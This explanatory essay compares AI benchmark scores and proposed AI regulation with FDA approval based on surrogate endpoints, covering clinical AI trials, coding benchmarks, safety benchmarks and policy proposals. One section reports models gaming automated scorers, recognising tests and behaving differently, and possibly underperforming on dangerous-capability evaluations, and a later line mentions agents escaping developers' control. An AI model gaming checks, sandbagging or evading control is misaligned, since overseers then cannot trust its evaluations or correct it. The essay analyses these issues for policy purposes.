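Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on judging how urgently patients needed care. Some of the failures came from the exam-style format, which restricted the models' answers in ways that a patient typing a question at home would not.

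### Two trials in African clinics

Health workers might use a model's advice better than the public does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with three years of training drafted care plans for 660 patients and revised them after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient independently. For most patients, the doctor also compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

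The model looked useful by several measures. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and said after 95 percent of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the model's feedback reduced that share by 16 percentage points.

The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients found a reduction of less than 4 points, which could easily have been chance. Among all 450 patients in the blinded comparison, the share of plans with an error fell by only 0.9 points, from 64 percent. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

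It isn't clear which doctors were right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, while the doctors at the clinic had met the patients and may have known which of them would keep to a treatment. For ethical reasons, the clinics used neither of the health worker's plans to treat anyone, so the ratings can't be checked against the patients' health, and both sets are surrogates.

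The health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Fully qualified doctors can have the same difficulty. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 doctors answering questions about skin conditions.

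*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured what happened to patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes from the AI group more highly. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it.

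The main endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, as they did for rosiglitazone. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group.

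Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But only about 20 in 1,000 control patients had a treatment failure, so 13 fewer would be a large relative improvement.

The researchers would have preferred to compare hospital admissions and deaths, but the trial had only 33, and detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Drug companies use surrogates for the same reason. As with drugs, the surrogate result got more attention. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reported the better decisions in its headline and mentioned the lack of a significant change in patient outcomes only in the text below.

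### Coding scores and finished software

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer usefully measured coding ability.

OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in the training data of leading models. Faulty tests lower a model's score and prior exposure to the problems raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI reported similar concerns in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench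 Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

Even a benchmark without these faults might not predict whether AI makes programmers faster. In early 2025, METR tested AI's effect on speed in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

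The result applied to a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported on a second round with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks on which AI helps most. People who believe a product works are hard to recruit for a trial of it, as the Makena investigators found when American women did not want to risk a placebo.

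Finishing a task sooner may not produce more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because people still have to review the code, test it and decide whether it is worth releasing. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a program that a company writes for its own staff may be valuable without being downloaded. But someone who judged AI by the amount of code written would have greatly overestimated its effect on the software that reaches users.

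### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. People now apply this idea much more widely as Goodhart's law, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

The relationship between benchmark scores and ability breaks down because there is usually more than one way to raise a score. If nobody is trying to do well on a particular coding benchmark, the models with the best scores will mostly be the best at coding. But when scores bring customers and investment, developers have reason to look for ways to raise them other than making the model better at coding.

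Suppose one model can solve 64 percent of unfamiliar coding problems and has seen none of the 500 in a benchmark. It scores about 64 percent. Another can solve only 60 percent of unfamiliar problems, but it has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500. It gets those 100 right and solves 240 of the other 400, so it scores 68 percent and ranks above the first model despite being worse at unfamiliar problems.

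A model can memorise benchmark solutions without anyone cheating. The solutions to open-source problems are public, and developers train their models on public code. A developer that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score will also tend to favour versions that memorised more. New or secret problems help until developers begin to aim at the new benchmark too.

Drug companies also choose which compounds to develop partly by their effect on a surrogate such as blood sugar, so the drugs that reach large trials may be better at changing the surrogate than at helping patients. But companies cannot train a drug on its test results the way developers can train an AI model on a benchmark.

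### Refusal rates and other safety scores

The distance between score and outcome is often greatest for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that many rely on a chain of proxies. To measure a refusal rate, for example, researchers start with a harm they want to prevent, such as a violent attack, and write requests that someone planning one might make. They give the requests to a model, have a person or another model judge the replies, and report the share that were refusals.

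A model that refuses 98 percent of these requests does not necessarily prevent 98 percent of the harm. Someone can reword a refused request, try another model or search the internet. An answer may not lead to harm either, because the person may never act on it or may find that it doesn't work. The refusal rate in use may also differ from the test result if the test requests don't resemble the ones people really make. Yu and colleagues likewise note that halving a score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm.

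They also found that most of the benchmarks were narrow:

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks that its designers had already defined | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail results | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges rather than conversations | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
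| Distinguishes between more and less severe harm | 17% |

The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as trends, not precise measurements. A narrow test with a fixed list of requests is still a good way for a developer to check that a known problem stays solved, but it reveals much less about problems nobody has thought of.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request. They multiply the share of those requests that a model answers by the share of real conversations that contain one. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused requests about self-harm and requests for hateful or toxic content at similar rates, 97.8 percent and 95.1 percent. But requests for hateful content were almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. By this calculation, the model would give an unsafe answer about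 self-harm in roughly one in 90,000 conversations and a hateful answer in roughly one in 15,000.

This adjustment deals with only one of the steps from a benchmark score to results in use. In another example, the researchers estimate what a medium-sized AI service might have to pay each year because its model reproduces copyrighted text. They multiply the model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6 percent) by the share of queries in which users try to get around its safeguards (about 1 percent), the chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit (0.2 percent), the number of queries in a year (3.6 million) and the typical damages (about $31,600). The result is roughly $14,000 a year. Only the first of these five numbers comes from the benchmark, and an error in any of the others changes the estimate by the same proportion.

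A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. The researchers tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In conversations about suicide attempts, the replies of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the researchers' standard 12.5 percent of the time. Yet they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on surveys and assumptions, not a count of teenagers who came to harm. Even so, two models with the same score may need different levels of caution if one has far more users. Drug regulators face a similar question when a rare side effect appears in a drug that millions of people take.

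### When a model recognises or exploits the test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, although patients in a trial can sometimes tell that they are taking it, and their expectations may affect the results. For example, brain swelling revealed which patients were on aducanumab.

Some models can get a high score without doing the task. A model asked to write a program may discover how the automated scorer works and satisfy it without writing the program the user wanted. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

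METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

How to score an attempt that only fools the scorer depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants a working program gets nothing from such an attempt, so it makes sense to count it as a failure. That may be the wrong choice for someone trying to rule out a danger, because the model might have been able to do the task properly, and a failing mark would then understate its ability. The cheating is also worth reporting, since a model that exploits a scorer may exploit other weak controls after release.

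Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and researchers have found that some behave differently when they do. If a model is more careful in a test than in ordinary use, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use. If it underperforms on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, a developer may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. Repeating the test would not correct either error, because the model could behave the same way each time.

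Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. But more capable models may be better at detecting the remaining differences. Testers can't rule out that a model detected a test just because they saw no sign of it.

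## What an accelerated approval for AI would need

AI developers already release models based partly on test scores, much as drug companies win early approval based on a surrogate. Accelerated approval also requires the company to confirm the drug's benefit afterwards and lets the FDA withdraw the drug. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to confirm a model's benefit after release or letting a regulator withdraw the model. People who want an "FDA for AI" have mostly focused on whether a model should be released, although problems with accelerated approval often arise after a drug is approved.

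### The proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems and take licences away from companies that broke the rules. He also wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass" before release, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) set out a fuller plan for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The British research institute used the FDA's oversight of Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, as its example. Under the plan, a developer would have to persuade a regulator that a model was safe before selling it, and outside auditors would check the evidence. After release, developers and the companies hosting a model would have to restrict,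 suspend or retire it if it proved harmful. The regulator could also make developers produce new evidence, the plan's closest equivalent to a confirmatory trial.

AI Now, an American research group, took no position on whether to create an agency, but it concluded that FDA-style review suits a particular application of AI better than a foundation model. A regulator can ask whether a tool for reading X-rays does that job safely, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. AI Now suggested that financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for foundation models.

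AI Now describes surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, as proxies that let the FDA judge a drug sooner. It says AI regulators could learn from the FDA's flexibility in choosing endpoints. But the same flexibility allowed the FDA to turn to amyloid plaque as a surrogate endpoint when aducanumab's clinical results conflicted.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Such a system works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, knows who makes it and can see that the tests took place. Reviewers also know roughly what might go wrong. For instance, they have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know what it can lead to.

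AI testers have no comparable list of harms with known probabilities, and they tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the financial stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The harm from an AI model may also spread well beyond its users, while a drug mainly endangers the patients who take it. A country that reviews models strictly would still be exposed to models built elsewhere. Even an unreleased model is a risk because a thief can copy it, whereas a drug that fails in testing can sit safely on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should approve some large training runs as well as releases. The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control and caused security incidents, as described in CNA's *Anthropic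 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Carpenter and Ezell mention surrogate endpoints once, as an example of how the FDA learned to approve drugs sooner, and do not compare them with AI tests. But they give evidence that duties after approval are hard to enforce. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31 percent, and had submitted another eight for review.

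Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA did not review most drugs before sale until the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators needed time to develop good tests, and companies needed time to build departments that could deal with regulators. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a problem with AI, because the worst harms might be impossible to reverse.

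### A molecule and a model

A patient who takes capmatinib today takes the same molecule that the company tested. AI developers, however, often update their models, and other companies fine-tune them (train them further on new data) or connect them to software tools. Any of these changes can affect what a model can do. A regulator that required new approval for every change would soon be overwhelmed. If it reviewed only changes that seemed important, it would need a quick test to identify them, and that test would be another surrogate. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that companies document the changes they plan or can foresee, which would help with routine updates but not with unexpected uses.

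AI models also don't stay on the market for long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control essay opposing pre-approval, says they often come and go within 10 to 15 months. Cancer drugs have typically taken years to move from accelerated to regular approval. A year-long study of an AI model might therefore report results just as most users were moving to the next model.

One way around this is to validate the benchmark instead of each model. If studies of several models showed that a benchmark score reliably predicted how much they helped people, a developer could use the benchmark for the next model without waiting for a new study. Viral load came to play this role for HIV drugs, which all worked in a similar way, but a new AI model may help people in a way that earlier ones did not.

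### Trials twice a year

Righetti proposed a system of this kind in his essay for METR on the novice laboratory trial. Developers would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, while researchers ran randomised trials about every six months to check what the benchmark scores meant for people doing real tasks. During periods of particular concern, researchers could recruit participants continuously and add new models as they appeared.

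At the first trial's price of $1.9 million, two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million. A benchmark is cheaper to reuse, but Righetti notes that models often beat a new benchmark within months, so the annual cost of benchmarks may not be much lower. He thinks AI companies could pool money for the trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would be easy, though giving each model its own group of people would cost more.

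The trials would also have to be larger to confirm that a model was safe. Suppose a regulator wanted to rule out a gain of more than *d* in the share of novices who finish the core tasks, and a share *p* would finish without a model. For an 80 percent chance of ruling out that gain when the model really adds nothing, each group needs roughly

2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people. In the 2025 trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group finished. At that rate, ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 100 people in each group, and ruling out 5 points takes about 390, or five times as many people as the 2025 trial had. Someone would have to decide what gain was tolerable, as the FDA did when it chose limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs.

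It would also take several years to learn whether benchmark scores predict uplift across models. If every trial tested two models in separate groups, researchers would have 12 comparisons after three years. By then the first models would be long out of date, and each estimate would still be imprecise.

Righetti's proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release. A model might be in use for months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. He considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. He says the proposal fails when nobody can undo the release, when the danger is too severe to accept even briefly, or when the wait for the next trial is too long. He also wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block dangerous requests can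 take months to develop.

### Taking a model back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access quickly. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not comply without shutting the models down for everyone. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

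The shutdown took far less time than the FDA needed to remove Makena, which stayed on sale for more than four years after its failed trial. But stopping access doesn't undo what users have learned from a model or recover a stolen copy. It can also disrupt businesses that depend on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to order it without strong evidence.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download and keep a copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take down harmful models. That would make the models harder to find, but people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them. "Release now, confirm later" is therefore a poor fit for published weights. A developer could instead offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights only after a trial, though researchers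 and small companies that need the weights would have to wait.

Legal grounds for withdrawal matter as well as technical means. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed it was showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

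The FDA can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval because of a failed confirmatory trial alone, as it did with Makena. Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar for halting a model. A trial in which a model doubled novices' success in the laboratory would probably not be enough, because it wouldn't show that an attack was imminent. The draft covers emergencies, but not a model whose developer has failed to confirm that it is safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models.

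### Who pays, and who chooses the test

Drug companies pay for their own trials, and since 1992 they have also paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. The fees give the agency enough staff, but AI Now warns that the FDA must regularly present its budget to the companies it regulates, which may give them leverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless recommends compulsory fees for AI, because a regulator without its own money would depend on the industry's expertise.

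Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their independent evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But if companies could also choose their evaluators, they might not rehire one that reported serious problems, which would give evaluators a reason to understate them. Pooled funding of the kind Righetti suggests would weaken this incentive, especially if a public body assigned the evaluators.

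The choice of test can matter as much as who pays for it. The FDA and a drug company usually agree on a trial's endpoints beforehand. Before CAST, the companies selling antiarrhythmic drugs had good reason to prefer counting extra heartbeats to counting deaths. AI Now makes a similar complaint about red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The AI company usually decides what the testers look for and how to measure it, and outsiders see little of the process.

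Carpenter and Ezell describe how drug companies earn much of their profit from new products and want to keep the FDA's trust for the next application, which gives them a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would. AI companies release models far more often than drug companies release drugs, so a regulator with power over each release would have frequent opportunities to penalise poor testing or an unfinished study. Without that power, it would have to rely on fines, which AI Now says large technology companies can treat as a routine expense.

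Drugs also face a second check after approval, because doctors can refuse to prescribe them and insurers can refuse to cover them, as Medicare largely did with aducanumab. AI Now finds few equivalent checks on AI. Large customers could refuse to buy a model that lacks trial evidence, but they have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers.

### What the rules require now

Many leading AI companies set their thresholds in written safety frameworks. A company names a harm, describes the abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely, and chooses tests for those abilities. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that developers can adapt.

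Suppose experts average about 22 percent on a virology test, and a company believes that a model scoring below 22 percent can't replace an expert. The company also expects that better prompts could raise a model's score by 5 points after release, so it treats only scores below 17 percent as reassuring. That threshold is less exact than it looks, because the 5 points are a guess and no data on actual attacks support the 22 percent.

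The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that don't comply. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following its code of practice, which asks them to monitor models after release. Monitoring may reveal that a test was misleading, but without a comparison group it's hard to tell how much a model contributed to any harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to get a model approved.

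On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

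The order therefore creates a test and a threshold, but only for cyber capabilities, and the threshold does not determine whether a company may release a model. The order also has no provision for checking the test's predictions afterwards or for withdrawing a model.

| | Accelerated drug approval | June 2026 executive order | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | FDA approval based on a surrogate or an early clinical effect | Voluntary government access and a classified cyber test | Testing by the developer, with periodic independent evaluation |
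| Afterwards | Confirmatory trial | No requirement | Periodic evaluation continues |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Include failure to confirm the benefit | None | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm |

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. In September the heads of six leading technology companies signed a further voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety auditors.

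Congress may go further. A draft bill in June would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. After Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The leading proposals included continuous independent evaluation, but lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should contain (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing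 AI's worst harms*, 2026).

An audit can establish whether a company ran its tests properly and followed its own framework, but to show that the tests predict harm, the auditor would also need data on what happens when people use the models.

### Two objections

Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government's voluntary process has in effect become a licensing system. OpenAI delayed a model after a reported White House request, and the government restricted Anthropic's models in a way the industry had not expected. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. He opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks the informal process may be worse, because a formal regulator has to give reasons that companies and scientists can challenge.

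His complaint about secrecy is strong, because outsiders can't tell whether a classified test measures what it is supposed to. Keeping the questions secret has a purpose, since developers could train a model on published ones. But a regulator could keep only the current questions secret and publish its methods, thresholds and retired questions. The Anthropic episode is weaker evidence against testing itself, because the government acted under export controls rather than the executive order.

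Londoño may also expect too much from formal procedure. The FDA had one for aducanumab, and its staff still worked unusually closely with Biogen. But the public meeting and written reasons gave critics something to challenge. Londoño wants Congress to set up a system with clear limits. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, has the opposite concern. She told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. A law with public standards and compulsory audits could address much of both concerns.

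The second objection is that delay causes deaths. Out of Control gives the example of beta-blockers. The FDA approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Regulators get the blame when a drug harms people, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do even more harm, because people use the same model for medicine, cybersecurity and much else.

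This is a serious argument against requiring proof of safety before every release. It is weaker against accelerated approval, which regulators created to reduce delay. The essay also says that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, but that figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work that no regulator requires a company to repeat for AI. The harm from holding back a model for a few months depends on how much better it is than the models people already have. Most people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one, unlike the patients who could no longer take zidovudine in 1991. But a delay could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs a better defence against a cyberattack.

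Out of Control also warns that approval would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and long delays. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares this concern and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. Lighter requirements work less well for catastrophic risks, since a small company can publish a dangerous model. In the United States, courts might also treat compulsory approval of a model that produces text as a restraint on speech, a constitutional problem that drug regulators do not face in the same form.

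### Which parts of the drug record carry over

Experience with drug approvals gives good reason to start a confirmatory study before release. Makena's investigators and METR both had trouble recruiting people who could already get the product. People in a comparison group might also secretly use a newly released model. Both problems arise because people can get the product outside the study, so they should affect AI trials however much models differ from drugs.

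Regulators also need to decide in advance what they will do if a study fails. The FDA kept Elevidys on the market after its main trial failed, and customers who depend on an AI model could similarly press the company to keep it available. A written rule could specify how large an uplift would require stronger safeguards and how long the developer would have to add them.

Other comparisons are much weaker. Early access to cancer drugs gave some patients extra months or years of life, but we can infer little from this about the value of releasing AI models early. Unlike a drug company seeking accelerated approval, an AI company can release a product that is only slightly better than its last one, and nobody has to weigh its benefits against its dangers. AI Now argues that regulators should require evidence that AI systems work, not only that they are safe, because otherwise regulators have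 no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the risk.

It would also be misleading to use the FDA's phrase and call a virology benchmark "reasonably likely" to predict an attack. The FDA can base that judgment on what happened to earlier patients, but there is no such record for catastrophic misuse of AI. Even a large, well-run trial with novices would only check the benchmark against another surrogate.
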